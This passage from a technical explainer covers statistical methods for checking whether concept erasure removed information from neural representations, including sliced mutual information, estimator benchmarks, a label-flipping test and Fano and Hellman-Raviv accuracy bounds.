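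For two discrete variables with known numbers of values, *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) first bounds how far the observed frequencies can be from the true ones, then how much the mutual information can change over that distance. Applied to a classifier's yes-or-no guesses and a binary label, this gives a margin of about 0.27 nats with 10,000 samples, nearly five times the Hoeffding term for the clipped loss.

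Betting also lets a tester collect data until the result is clear. With an ordinary confidence interval, checking after every batch and stopping at the first success raises the chance of a false positive. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) constructs intervals that remain valid whenever the tester stops. Someone auditing an eraser could therefore keep labelling new test examples and stop as soon as the gambler reaches 20 units, without weakening the 95% guarantee.

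## Does averaging over random projections avoid the problem?

Nearest-neighbour estimators work well in one dimension but fail in hundreds. Classifiers can handle hundreds of dimensions but may miss information they have not learned to use. Sliced mutual information is meant to avoid both problems. It projects the representation onto many random lines, estimates how much information each projection carries about the label, and averages the results, all without training a network.

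### Definition

For two random vectors X and Y, Goldfeld and Greenewald (2021), in *Sliced Mutual Information*, defined

SI(X;Y) = E[I(θᵀX; φᵀY)],

where the average is over independent random directions θ and φ, each drawn uniformly from all unit vectors. The products θᵀX and φᵀY are single numbers, so each term is the mutual information of two one-dimensional variables.

A label doesn't need projecting. Wongso, Ghosh and Motani (2023), in *Using Sliced Mutual Information to Study Memorization and Generalization*, project only the representation:

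SI(X;Z) = E[I(θᵀX; Z)].

Projecting the label as well would make no difference. If the label is one-hot encoded, projecting it onto a random direction almost surely gives each class a different number. This only renames the classes, which leaves the mutual information unchanged.

Each projection is a function of X, so by the data processing inequality the sliced value never exceeds I(X;Z). It is zero exactly when X and Z are independent. Goldfeld and Greenewald's proof uses the characteristic function, E[exp(i tᵀX)], which determines the distribution of X. If the sliced value is zero, θᵀX has the same distribution in every class for almost every direction θ, so the classes' characteristic functions agree at every multiple of each such θ. These multiples cover almost all of the space, and characteristic functions are continuous, so the functions agree everywhere. The classes therefore have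 the same distribution.

If X takes only finitely many values, the sliced mutual information equals I(X;Z), because a random direction almost surely maps each value to a different number. For the label that is the product of two signs, the sliced mutual information is therefore the full bit. This is the same injectivity argument as before, and it is just as fragile when there is noise.

### Estimation

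With n labelled representations, the procedure is:

1. Draw m random directions. To get one, draw d independent standard normal numbers and divide the vector by its length.
2. Project all n representations onto each direction.
3. Estimate the mutual information between the projected values and the label, for instance with Ross's estimator.
4. Average the m estimates.

Goldfeld and Greenewald bound the expected error by M/(2√m) + δ(n), where m is the number of random directions, M is the largest information in any projection, and δ(n) is the error of the one-dimensional estimator with n samples. The first term comes from using a limited number of directions. Values between 0 and M have a standard deviation of at most M/2, so the average of m of them has a standard error of at most M/(2√m). M is at most the label's entropy H(Z), so with a balanced binary label and 1,000 directions, the first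 term is at most 0.011 nats.

For two vectors with sufficiently smooth densities, δ(n) shrinks like n^(−1/2) up to logarithmic factors, regardless of dimension. The corresponding rate for ordinary mutual information is n^(−1/(d_x+d_y)). Wongso and colleagues found that 1,000 directions and 10,000 samples generally gave stable estimates for network layers and labels.

### How much a random direction catches

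In the running example, only one of 768 directions carries information about the label. Let θ₁ be the component of a random direction θ along it. Projecting onto θ leaves the noise at standard deviation 1 but reduces the distance between the class means from 3 to 3|θ₁|. The squares of the 768 components of θ sum to 1, so θ₁² is 1/768 on average. For two Gaussian classes a small distance δ apart, the mutual information is about p(1−p)δ²/2, which gives

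SI(X;Z) ≈ p(1−p) · 9/(2 · 768) ≈ 0.0015 nats.

The true mutual information is 0.53 nats, about 360 times the sliced value of 0.0015 nats. Even Ross's estimator applied to all 768 dimensions was much closer, at 0.21 nats. More samples or directions would not help, because 0.0015 nats is the correct sliced value.

Classes that do not overlap can also have low sliced mutual information. Wongso and colleagues proved a lower bound on it for balanced binary labels whose classes mostly lie in two separate balls. If each class lies entirely inside its ball, the bound in bits is the probability that the balls' projections onto a random line do not overlap. For balls of radius 1 with centres 4 apart, this probability is 50% in three dimensions, about 12% in ten and practically zero in 768, while the ordinary mutual information is always one bit. Wongso and colleagues regard this sensitivity to geometry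 as an advantage, because wide gaps between classes and few dimensions tend to go with good generalisation.

Differences in spread, which LEACE leaves behind, can fade even faster. Suppose two classes have equal means and variance 1 in all 768 coordinates, except that the first coordinate has variance 4 in one class. The variances along θ then differ by 3θ₁². By the small-difference formula for covariances, the information depends on the square of this difference, so it shrinks like 1/d² instead of 1/d. The sliced value is about 0.000003 nats, compared with 0.093 nats in the first coordinate alone. With 10,000 samples, fitting one unnecessary variance per slice would bias a plug-in estimate upward by 0.00005 nats, about 17 times the sliced value.

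If instead all 768 coordinates have variances 1 and 4, so does every projection, and the sliced value is 0.093 nats for any d. Ross's estimator gave −3.1 nats for these data in the full space, so slicing is an improvement here. But the true mutual information is close to 0.693 nats, and slicing misses most of it because no single line can combine the evidence from many coordinates.

### Why a fall does not prove a loss

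Sliced information does not satisfy the data processing inequality. Goldfeld and Greenewald give an example in which X₁ and X₂ are independent standard normal variables and Y = X₁. Multiplying X₂ by a positive number below 1 raises the sliced information between (X₁, X₂) and Y, because X₂ then adds less noise to each projection. The mutual information stays the same, because the multiplication is invertible. The same problem arises with labels, since Y is a single number and is not projected.

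An eraser could use this to lower the sliced value without removing any information. In the running example, multiplying the 767 noise coordinates by 10 cuts the sliced value by a factor of 100, to 0.000015 nats, but leaves the mutual information at 0.53 nats. Conversely, replacing every noise coordinate with a copy of the informative one raises the sliced value from 0.0015 to 0.53 nats, although the representation gains no information about the label.

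LEACE can also cause a misleading fall in sliced mutual information. Suppose the class means are 3 apart in one coordinate, and the classes have variances 1 and 4 in another. LEACE removes the difference in means, and the sliced value falls by 99.8%, from 0.0015 to 0.000003 nats. But the second coordinate still contains 0.093 nats of information about the class, at least a seventh of the original mutual information.

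Whitening the representation before slicing prevents some of these errors. If two versions of the data are related by an invertible linear map, their whitened forms differ only by a rotation, which does not affect an average over all directions. Rescaling coordinates therefore no longer changes the sliced value. However, whitening does not prevent the dilution. In the running example, it shrinks the informative direction, which has the largest variance, and lowers the sliced value to 0.0005 nats.

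### The case against slicing two vectors

Semenenko, Butakov and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Slicing*, argue that sliced information is a deceptive measure of dependence. In their main example, X and Y are d-dimensional Gaussian vectors, each with independent standard normal coordinates, and each coordinate of X has correlation ρ with the matching coordinate of Y. The mutual information between X and Y is −(d/2) ln(1 − ρ²), which grows with d.

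Projecting the vectors onto θ and φ gives two normal variables with correlation ρθᵀφ, so

SI(X;Y) = −½ E[ln(1 − ρ²(θᵀφ)²)].

In many dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, and (θᵀφ)² averages 1/d. The sliced value is therefore roughly ρ²/(2d). The exact closed form is

SI(X;Y) = (ρ²/(2d)) · ₃F₂(1, 1, 3/2; d/2 + 1, 2; ρ²),

where ₃F₂ is a generalised hypergeometric function, a power series in ρ² that starts with 1.

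As ρ² approaches 1, each vector determines the other and the mutual information goes to infinity, but the sliced value levels off at no more than 3/(d − 1). For d = 10, it levels off at 0.059 nats. *k-Sliced Mutual Information* (Goldfeld, Greenewald and colleagues, 2022) had already shown that for Gaussian vectors the sliced value typically falls in proportion to 1/d. It also found that the error from using a limited number of directions can shrink as the dimension grows, which it calls a blessing of dimensionality. Semenenko and colleagues reply that the error may shrink because the sliced value itself approaches zero.

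Semenenko and colleagues tested whether the pattern extends beyond this example, using synthetic data from four families of distributions, three of them not Gaussian, with independent pairs of coordinates. Each run used 10,000 samples, 128 pairs of projections and the KSG estimator with one neighbour, and they ran every configuration ten times. In all four families, the sliced mutual information levelled off early as the mutual information grew, and the plateau fell roughly as 1/d. They acknowledge that these tests include no highly nonlinear distributions, such as structured images, and that their closed forms cover only Gaussians.

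They attribute the problem to a bias towards repeated information over new information. One experiment sent five nearly identical coordinates through a channel that added a little Gaussian noise, and measured the mutual information between input and output. Standardising the coordinates kept them nearly identical, while whitening made them uncorrelated, so each could carry different information. For uniformly distributed inputs, whitening raised the mutual information from 3.04 to 7.48 nats but lowered the sliced mutual information from 1.82 to 0.17.

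The closed form, the limit of 3/(d − 1) and these experiments all apply to the case where both variables are projected. In the main Gaussian example, every direction θ is equally informative about the whole of Y, and information is lost because θ and φ rarely match. A concept label has no φ to match, so the limit does not apply, as the 0.093 nats in the example with variances 1 and 4 shows. Repetition still raises the sliced value, which grew about 360-fold when the informative coordinate was copied.

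### Slicing as a test of dependence

Goldfeld and Greenewald proposed their quantity as a separate measure of dependence, not as an estimate of mutual information, and they warn against treating it as a proxy. A small value is not a problem when testing whether two variables are dependent, as long as it can be distinguished from noise.

One study compared tests based on sliced and ordinary mutual information for five kinds of dependence between continuous vectors X and Y, using the same nearest-neighbour method for both and 1,000 slices. The sliced test was at least as good in every case. Its advantage was largest when the vectors shared only a few features, and small when each coordinate of Y depended on a different coordinate of X.

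In the running example, the 0.0015 nats should also be detectable. Projections of the noise onto nearly perpendicular directions are almost independent, so much of the estimation error averages out across slices. If the result clearly differs from estimates for shuffled labels, the representation still depends on the label. Finding no difference is weak evidence of erasure, because a variance difference confined to one coordinate would change the average far too little to detect.

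Wongso and colleagues defend the average for another purpose, measuring "average usable information". In their experiments, the sliced information between a layer and the label generally rose with depth in trained networks, and networks with more of it in the second-to-last layer usually had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. But they note that the very high dimension of convolutional layers biases the value downward, which complicates comparisons between layers. For privacy, the average is the wrong quantity because an attacker with labelled examples would look for the most informative direction instead of picking one at random.

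### Projecting onto more dimensions

The k-sliced mutual information replaces random lines with random k-dimensional subspaces:

SI_k(X;Z) = E[I(AᵀX; Z)],

where A is a random d × k matrix with perpendicular columns of length 1. Goldfeld and colleagues prove, for two vectors, that this version is also zero only under independence and that it never decreases as k grows. When k = d, it equals the ordinary mutual information.

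In the running example, a random k-dimensional subspace captures on average k/768 of the squared distance between the means. The sliced value is about 0.014 nats for k = 10 and 0.13 nats for k = 100, which is still only a quarter of the true value. Estimating the information in 100 dimensions also brings back the difficulties that slicing was meant to avoid. A modest k can still improve a test. In Goldfeld and colleagues' experiments, k = 1 worked best when two vectors shared a single feature, and k = 2 generally worked best when they shared a two-dimensional signal.

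### Searching for the best projection

Tsur, Goldfeld and Greenewald (2023), in *Max-Sliced Mutual Information*, take the maximum over projections instead of the average. For a label, this is

max over A of I(AᵀX; Z).

It is also a lower bound on I(X;Z) and is zero only when X and Z are independent. Unlike the average, it cannot rise under an affine erasure, because every projection of the edited representation is a linear function of the original. Invertible linear maps leave it unchanged, so rescaling the noise does not lower it. It can still fall without any loss of mutual information, for example when an edit removes a direction that encodes the label but leaves a copy spread over more than k directions.

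The table compares the average over lines with the best single line for balanced Gaussian classes in 768 dimensions. All values are in nats.

| Difference between the classes | Mutual information | Average line | Best line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means 3 apart in one direction | 0.53 | 0.0015 | 0.53 |
| Variances 1 and 4 in one coordinate | 0.093 | 0.000003 | 0.093 |
| Variances 1 and 4 in every coordinate | 0.69 | 0.093 | 0.093 |

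When the classes have the same mean, no direction separates them linearly, so the search has to find differences in spread or shape. For Gaussian classes, the best line is one where the ratio of the class variances is most extreme. In other cases, the search can find information that neither means nor covariances reveal. For example, the label might be the product of three independent signs. Along the direction (1, 1, 1), the signs add up to 3, 1, −1 or −3, and the label alternates between +1 and −1 from each value to the next. Projecting onto this line therefore keeps the whole bit of information about the label, even with a little noise. A linear classifier cannot recover the whole bit because it can only split the line once.

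Tsur and colleagues estimate the maximum by training a critic whose first layer reduces the input to k numbers. When the other variable is a label, a classifier with such a first layer is enough. The MLP that Avitan and colleagues trained after LEACE has 128 hidden units, so its held-out bound is also a lower bound on the max-sliced information for k = 128.

For two continuous vectors with smooth densities on a bounded region, the error provably shrinks like n^(−1/2) if the network grows with the sample size n. The proof assumes that training finds the best critic, and the constant in the error bound depends on the size of the region, which usually grows with the dimension. The search can also overfit, so the estimate must come from held-out data.

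The choice of k matters when the information is spread over many directions. Tsur and colleagues trained an 80-dimensional representation of US census tracts to predict child poverty while hiding the share of women in the population. They penalised the representation's max-sliced information about that share, then used neural networks to find a function of the representation and a function of the share that were as correlated as possible. This correlation was 0.795 without a penalty, 0.220 with k = 1 and 0.026 with k = 6, while the corresponding score for child poverty stayed at about 0.95. The k = 1 penalty, which considers only projections onto a single line, therefore left much of the dependence in place. A better attacker might recover more even with k = 6, since 0.026 is only the highest correlation these networks found.

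## How accurate are the estimators when the true answer is known?

Most of the examples so far used Gaussian classes, because their mutual information is easy to calculate. Real representations are rarely Gaussian, so researchers comparing estimators have looked for more realistic data whose mutual information is still known.

### Building data with a known answer

For some distributions, mutual information can be calculated exactly. For two jointly normal variables with correlation ρ, it is −½ ln(1 − ρ²) nats, which is 0.41 nats when ρ is 0.75. Most estimators do well on such data, so testing them on it overstates their accuracy on harder data.

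A continuous map that never merges two points leaves the mutual information unchanged, so one can distort the data without changing the true answer. *Beyond Normal* (Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues, 2023) built 40 tasks from normal and heavy-tailed Student distributions, many of them using such maps. The maps lengthened the tails, squeezed each coordinate between 0 and 1, rolled a line into a spiral, or rotated each point around the origin by an angle that grows with its distance from the origin.

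There is no formula for the mutual information between real images or texts, but researchers can set it by controlling what two of them share. Two different images drawn independently from the same randomly chosen class have only their class in common. If the class can be read from either image without error, their mutual information is the entropy of the class. Lee and Rhee (2024), in *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets*, paired images of handwritten zeros and ones in this way, which gives 1 bit. Tiling four independent pairs into larger images gives 4 bits. They did the same with BERT representations of film reviews, after fine-tuning BERT to make the class easy to decode.

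To get amounts in between, they switch the class of the second image with probability β before drawing it. The mutual information is then

I(X;Y) = H(C) · (1 − h(β)),

where H(C) is the entropy of the class and h(β) is the entropy, in bits, of an event with probability β. Switching 11% of the classes halves the information, and switching 50% removes it.

### What the first benchmarks found

Czyż and colleagues tested each estimator on 10,000 samples. The KSG nearest-neighbour estimator was accurate for normal data in which all coordinates were correlated. It did much worse when only two pairs of coordinates carried the information and the rest were noise. With 5 coordinates per variable, its estimate was about 70% of the true value, and with 25 it was only 10%. Neural estimators were stable on these tasks. Uninformative coordinates also weaken nearest-neighbour methods in the running example,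 where only one coordinate in 768 is informative.

The distortions changed the estimates but not the true values. Neural estimators were accurate up to about 5 nats for normal data, but only up to about 2 nats after the rotation. An eraser could likewise lower an estimate just by rearranging the representation.

Lee and Rhee found that some estimators stayed accurate even with 10,000 dimensions. The choice of layer mattered more than the number of dimensions. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, estimates were accurate for the upper layers but could be far off for the lower ones. By the data processing inequality, the lower layers contain at least as much information about the class as the upper ones, so the estimators must have missed some of it, probably because the network had not yet separated the classes. An estimator that works on a model's last layer may therefore fail on a middle layer,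 where researchers often erase concepts.

### Estimating information with diffusion models

Neither benchmark tested diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators. To train one, researchers add increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to the data. The network learns the score of the noisy data, which is the gradient of the log density and points towards denser regions.

Franzese, Bounoua and Michiardi (2023), in *MINDE*, calculate mutual information from such scores. For a label, the method needs the score s(x, t | z) of the representations in class z and the score s(x, t) of all representations together. If g(t) sets how fast the noise grows at time t, and the noise eventually swamps the data, then

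I(X;Z) = ½ ∫ g(t)² · E‖s(X_t, t | Z) − s(X_t, t)‖² dt.

If the label makes no difference to the distribution, the two scores are equal and the integral is zero.

Suppose we add noise of variance t to the running example. Along the informative axis, the two scores then differ by (μ − μ̂)/(1 + t), where μ is the mean of the point's own class (+1.5 or −1.5) and μ̂ is the average value of μ given the noisy point. The scores differ mainly where the label is in doubt. Integrating over all noise levels gives the correct 0.53 nats.

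In the other 767 coordinates the true scores are identical, but a network learns them only approximately. Errors that both learned scores share cancel out. Any remaining difference adds to the estimate, because the formula squares it. When the true mutual information is zero, the estimate consists entirely of such differences, so it can only be too high. With g(t) = 1, a difference of 0.05 in each of 768 coordinates over one unit of time adds ½ · 768 · 0.05² = 0.96 nats, more than the entropy of a binary label. MINDE is therefore badly suited to confirming that an erasure is complete.

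MINDE's estimate can also be too low. Foresti and colleagues point out that training starts with a small amount of noise already in the data, so MINDE misses information in finer details. Starting with less noise requires more samples. In general, the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true mutual information.

Franzese and colleagues report that MINDE was more accurate than the main alternatives, especially on difficult distributions. It was also the first neural estimator to pass all of Song and Ermon's tests of data processing and additivity. However, it requires a lot of computation. For images of handwritten digits, Foresti and colleagues trained a network with 14.4 million parameters for 500,000 steps.

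Normalising flows, another generative approach, are invertible networks that transform each variable into a simpler one, often a Gaussian. This preserves the mutual information, so it can then be calculated with a simple formula, provided the transformed variables have the joint distribution the formula assumes.

### The 2026 benchmark

In July 2026, Foresti and colleagues compared seven estimators: KSG, a weighted version of the Kozachenko-Leonenko estimator (WKL), MINE, NWJ, InfoNCE and two versions of MINDE. MINDE-C learns the distribution of one variable given the other, and MINDE-J learns the joint distribution of both.

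Most of the synthetic tests used 10,000 samples, one to three coordinates per variable and true mutual information from 0 to 10 nats. The distributions included normal, uniform and Student-t variables, and two cases in which one variable was discrete. Harder tests used invertible networks trained to bend normal data into shapes such as circles, moons and an S-shaped sheet. Other tests used real images paired by class.

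Their main conclusion is that no class of estimator wins everywhere. In one experiment, they gave the estimators 100,000 samples of correlated normal variables and raised the number of coordinates, with 2 nats of information in each. These are the average estimates in nats:

| Coordinates per variable | True value | KSG | MINE | InfoNCE | MINDE-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.98 | 1.80 | 1.97 |
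| 4 | 8 | 7.38 | 6.66 | 5.95 | 7.81 |
| 16 | 32 | 8.14 | 9.81 | 6.24 | 31.00 |
| 64 | 128 | 4.95 | 9.51 | 6.24 | 99.58 |

KSG was the most accurate with one coordinate, and with 16 or more, MINDE-C was much more accurate than the others shown here. InfoNCE stopped at 6.24 nats, its cap for batches of 512. WKL averaged 61 nats in the last case, but the standard deviation between runs was about 24 nats.

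The ranking changes when there are few samples. For four coordinates and a true value of 8 nats, MINDE-C gave 360 nats from 100 samples, 29 from 1,000 and 8.12 from 10,000. MINE gave between 6.2 and 6.8 nats at every sample size.

The shape of the variables' distributions also affected the estimates. MINDE-C's estimate fell from about 100 nats to 50 when the 64 normal coordinates were replaced with uniform ones that had exactly the same dependence.

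The results for small amounts of information are more relevant to concept labels. This table gives the average errors in nats:

| Estimator | Normal data, true value 1 | One variable discrete, true value 1 | S-shaped sheet, true value 1 | Image features, 16 dimensions, true value 0.5 | Image features, 512 dimensions, true value 0.5 | Raw digit images, true value 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
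| KSG | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.00 | too slow | too slow |
| WKL | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.50 | too slow | too slow |
| MINE | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| NWJ | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| InfoNCE | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.03 | too slow |
| MINDE-C | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.14 | unstable | 0.18 |

In the discrete test, one variable is normally distributed and the other indicates which of several intervals the first falls in. This resembles a representation and its label. Every estimator except WKL and MINDE-J did reasonably well. Even when the true mutual information was 5 nats, KSG's error was only 0.15, while MINE's was 0.54.

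When the variables were independent, so that the true mutual information was zero, KSG, MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE had an average error of 0.00 nats in every test they completed. For KSG, this agrees with what Kraskov and colleagues had observed. MINDE-C was off by at most 0.07 nats in all but one test, where it was off by 1.77 nats. MINDE-J had an error of 4.06 nats on the 16-dimensional image features.

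However, an estimator can easily be exact when the true value is zero. In the discrete test, WKL's errors were 0.00, 1.00 and 2.00 for true values of 0, 1 and 2, so it seems to have returned zero every time. A critic that has learned nothing also gives zero. On the raw digit images, NWJ was exact when the true value was zero but off by 0.41 nats when it was 0.5 nats, an error that testing only on independent data would not have revealed.

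Foresti and colleagues took their image features from a ResNet they had trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. In the largest test, MINE and InfoNCE recovered nearly all of the ln 10 = 2.30 nats, so the features must separate the classes almost perfectly. The same kind of estimator failed completely on the raw photographs. Foresti and colleagues therefore recommend compressing the data first, even for neural estimators. That advice is harder to follow after an erasure, because the eraser has removed the features that made the classes easy to tell apart.

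### A protocol with checks

*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) starts from the complaint that neural estimators give no warning when they fail. Its protocol makes them more reliable if the dependence between the variables involves only a few underlying dimensions. The critic compresses each variable to k numbers and scores a pair by the dot product of the two results. The steps are:

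1. Split the data into γ equal parts that do not overlap, for γ from 1 to 10.
2. Train the critic on each part, and find the point in training where the held-out value peaks. Record the training-set value at that point.
3. Repeat with larger k until the estimates stop rising.
4. Plot the estimates against γ and fit a quadratic curve. If the quadratic coefficient is more than a tenth of the linear one, drop the largest γ and fit again.
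5. If the remaining range shrinks to γ = 5 or less, report that the estimate is unreliable.
6. Otherwise, fit a straight line, check that the points scatter evenly around it, and extend it to γ = 0, which represents an infinite sample.

Holmes and Nemenman had warned against such extrapolation. The new protocol, which Nemenman co-authored, allows it only when the drift is nearly linear.

In the main test, random networks turned two sets of 10 underlying variables into 500-dimensional datasets with 4 bits of mutual information between them. The protocol estimated 4.1 ± 0.2 bits from 256 samples and 3.7 ± 0.1 bits from 16,384. The error bar was narrower with the larger sample, but it excluded the true value. On that larger sample, KSG's estimates ranged from 1 to 2.8 bits, and the two versions of MINDE gave 131 and 412 bits.

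Performance fell sharply as the number of underlying dimensions grew. With 100 dimensions instead of 10, the critic detected only part of the 4 bits, even with about 100,000 samples. With 500 it did even worse, because each dimension carried only 0.008 bits.

The protocol also worked on noisy 784-pixel images of digits paired by class. It estimated 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 samples, and the true value was about 3.3. Training one critic on these images took roughly 20 seconds. For noisy CIFAR-10 photographs, the estimate settled quickly at about 3 bits when the critic used a frozen, pretrained ResNet, but kept rising with the sample size when the whole network was trained from scratch. This difference supports using a model's own later layers as part of the critic.

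The checks miss some failures. Two of Czyż and colleagues' rotation tasks, with 3 and 5 coordinates per variable, have a true mutual information of 1.02 nats. A critic with 16 units per hidden layer gave estimates of 0.69 ± 0.04 and 0.64 ± 0.04, and both passed the test for curvature. A critic with 256 units gave 0.99 and 1.04, but the test flagged the 1.04 as unreliable. The paper warns that a straight line proves little if the critic is too weak.

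After an erasure, the main worry is that the critic is too weak to detect any remaining dependence, which can happen even when that dependence is low-dimensional. For any binary label, the best critic needs only one number from the representation, the log odds of the two classes, so the dependence is as low-dimensional as possible. But those log odds might be a complicated function of hundreds of coordinates, and the protocol cannot show whether the critic network has learned that function.

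### How far do these results apply to an erased concept?

Much of the difficulty in these benchmarks comes from high mutual information. Foresti and colleagues note that two normal variables with a correlation of 0.999999 share 6.56 nats, so an error in the sixth decimal place can change the answer noticeably. Mutual information with a binary label is at most 0.69 nats, so this problem never arises there, and MINDE-C's lead at 128 nats is not a reason to choose it for concept erasure.

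Czyż and colleagues' tasks cover a better range, up to about 2 nats, but all their variables are continuous and none of the tasks has a true value of zero. The image tests do include zero. They are harder than the erasure problem because the estimator has to recognise the class in two images instead of reading one label, but much easier because they require a class that can be decoded without error. After LEACE, what remains of the class is usually a nonlinear pattern that even a good network recovers only partly.

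The benchmarks also barely test the estimators on residues much smaller than half a nat, since few of their nonzero true values are that small. An error of 0.05 nats is minor when the true value is 1 nat, but it could hide a small leak or suggest one where none exists.

### Testing an estimator by flipping labels

A better test uses one's own representations, with the same layer and sample size as in the planned experiment. It needs a balanced binary label that a classifier can predict from the unedited representation almost without error. Flip each value of the label independently with probability β. Someone who sees the representation still knows the original label, but is left with h(β) bits of uncertainty about the flipped one. The flipped label is still balanced, with an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is

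I(X;Z′) = 1 − h(β) bits.

This is Lee and Rhee's method applied to a label instead of a second image. Several values of β give a scale of known amounts:

| Labels flipped | Mutual information (bits) | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 100% |
| 11% | 0.50 | 89% |
| 25% | 0.19 | 75% |
| 40% | 0.029 | 60% |
| 45% | 0.007 | 55% |
| All shuffled | 0 | 50% |

The test needs both the shuffled labels and the 11% flip. An estimator that always returns zero would pass with shuffled labels, and one that mistakes noise for information could pass with the 11% flip, where the true answer is half a bit. The rows in between show how little remaining information the estimator can detect. If its results with 40% of labels flipped look the same as with shuffled labels, it can't distinguish 0.029 bits from complete erasure.

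With 10,000 samples, chance variation in the number of flips changes the true value by about 0.01 bits, so flipping exactly 11% of each class is better. One should also remove duplicate inputs first, as with nearest-neighbour estimates.

For more than two classes, Foresti and colleagues describe a similar procedure that replaces a share ε of the labels with random ones. If K classes are equally common, a label stays the same with probability s = 1 − ε(1 − 1/K), and the mutual information in nats is

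ln K + s ln s + (1 − s) ln(ε/K).

For 18 equally common part-of-speech tags, replacing 31% of the labels leaves about half of the 4.17 bits.

Flipping labels changes the amount of information but not how easy it is to find. In an unedited representation, a linear classifier can often predict the concept, so an estimator may pass the test and still miss the nonlinear patterns that LEACE leaves behind. An artificial label defined on the erased representation can test for those patterns. After one coordinate is centred, the label is 1 if the coordinate's absolute value is above the median absolute value and 0 otherwise. The representation determines this label exactly, so flipping 11% of the labels again leaves half a bit. If the coordinate is symmetric around zero, both classes have the same mean along it, so no linear predictor that uses only this coordinate has a lower expected cross-entropy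 loss than a constant guess. A single threshold can still get 75% of the unflipped labels right, so accuracy is the wrong measure for checking that the label is hidden from such predictors.

Using the product of the signs of two or three coordinates makes the pattern harder. The classes may then be slightly unbalanced. If they are, the true mutual information is the entropy of the flipped label minus h(β).

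## How well could anyone predict the concept from what remains?

Suppose a hospital knows that its radiograph representations still contain 0.1 bits of information about chest tubes after erasure. It will want to know how often a recipient could correctly guess whether a patient had one. Two inequalities use the mutual information to give an upper and a lower bound on the best possible predictor's accuracy.

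### Fano's inequality

Robert Fano derived the first inequality in the early 1950s. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) describes it as the oldest tool for proving that no algorithm can perform a task, and arguably still the most versatile.

Let Ẑ be any predictor's guess from the representation, and let e be the probability that it is wrong. For a label with K classes,

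H(Z|X) ≤ h(e) + e ln(K − 1),

where h(e) is again the entropy of an event with probability e, here in nats. To prove this, imagine someone who sees only the guess and wants to learn the true label:

1. They first ask whether the guess is wrong. The answer has an entropy of at most h(e).
2. If the guess is right, they now know the label. If it is wrong, which happens with probability e, K − 1 classes remain, and the uncertainty is at most ln(K − 1). On average this adds at most e ln(K − 1).
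3. The two steps together bound H(Z|Ẑ). The guess is a function of X, so by the data processing inequality H(Z|X) is no larger.

Subtracting both sides from H(Z) gives

I(X;Z) ≥ H(Z) − h(e) − e ln(K − 1).

With two classes the last term is zero, which leaves I(X;Z) ≥ H(Z) − h(e).

The inequality holds for every predictor, so if little information remains, every predictor must make many mistakes. With 18 equally common part-of-speech tags and 0.1 bits remaining, no predictor can be right more than 15.9% of the time, which is still almost three times the 5.6% expected by chance.

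### The Hellman-Raviv bound

Fano's inequality allows the best predictor to be much worse than this. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, proved a limit in the other direction. If e* is the Bayes error and entropies are in bits, then

e* ≤ ½ H(Z|X) = ½ [H(Z) − I(X;Z)].

For two classes the proof is short. If the less likely class has probability q given a representation, the best guess there is wrong with probability q. The entropy h(q) is concave and equals 2q at q = 0 and q = ½, so it is at least 2q in between. Averaging over all representations gives H(Z|X) ≥ 2e*.

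Hellman and Raviv extend this to more classes by induction. They merge the most likely class with another, which leaves one fewer class, and the bound already holds for that case. The bound also holds for telling the two merged classes apart, because that is a two-class problem. Adding the two inequalities gives the result.

With many classes the bound is often useless. For the 18 tags with 0.1 bits remaining, it says only that the error rate is at most 2.03, which is already certain because no error rate can exceed 1. Hu and Xing (2013), in *A New Approach of Deriving Bounds between Entropy and Error*, credit Kovalevskij with a sharper version from 1965. In that version, H(Z|X) is at least log₂ k when the Bayes error is (k−1)/k, for each whole number k up to K, and the bound is linear between these points. For the tags, it implies that the best predictor is right at least 6.0% of the time.

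### The possible accuracies for a balanced label

For a balanced binary label, the two inequalities bound the best achievable accuracy a in terms of the mutual information I, measured in bits. Hellman and Raviv's inequality gives the lower bound, a ≥ ½ + I/2. Fano's gives the upper bound through 1 − h(a) ≤ I, where h is the binary entropy function.

| Mutual information (bits) | Lowest possible best accuracy | Highest possible best accuracy |
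|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 89.0% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 68.4% |
| 0.05 | 52.5% | 63.1% |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 55.9% |
| 0.001 | 50.05% | 51.9% |

In the running example before erasure, 0.76 bits allows anything from 88% to 96%, and the true value is 93.3%.

For a given amount of mutual information, the best possible accuracy is highest when every representation leaves the same uncertainty about the concept. With two classes and 0.1 bits of mutual information, the more likely class then always has a probability of 68.4%. With more than two classes, to reach the highest accuracy, the remaining classes must also be equally likely.

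At the lower edge, the representation determines the label for some inputs and gives no information about it for the rest. *A Tight Upper Bound on Mutual Information* (Hledík, Sokolowski and Tkačik, 2018) proves the general form of this condition, which is that at each representation, all classes that are still possible must be equally likely. For a balanced binary label and 0.1 bits, the representation determines the label for 10% of inputs, and guesses on the other 90% are right half the time, so the accuracy is 10% + 45% = 55%.

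For privacy, the lower end of the accuracy range may be worse than the upper end, because a recipient who is right 55% of the time overall could know the medical history of one patient in ten for certain.

When little information remains, the maximum advantage over chance is proportional to the square root of that information. Reducing the information a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 0.001 bits, therefore reduces the maximum advantage only about tenfold, from 18.4 to 1.9 percentage points.

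### What an observed accuracy implies

Fano's inequality can also be used to get a lower bound on the mutual information from a classifier's accuracy. If a classifier is right 93.3% of the time on a balanced label, the mutual information is at least 1 − h(0.067) bits, apart from sampling error in the test score. This is the earlier lower bound of 0.65 bits for the running example. The classifier doesn't have to be the best one, because a better one would only raise the bound.

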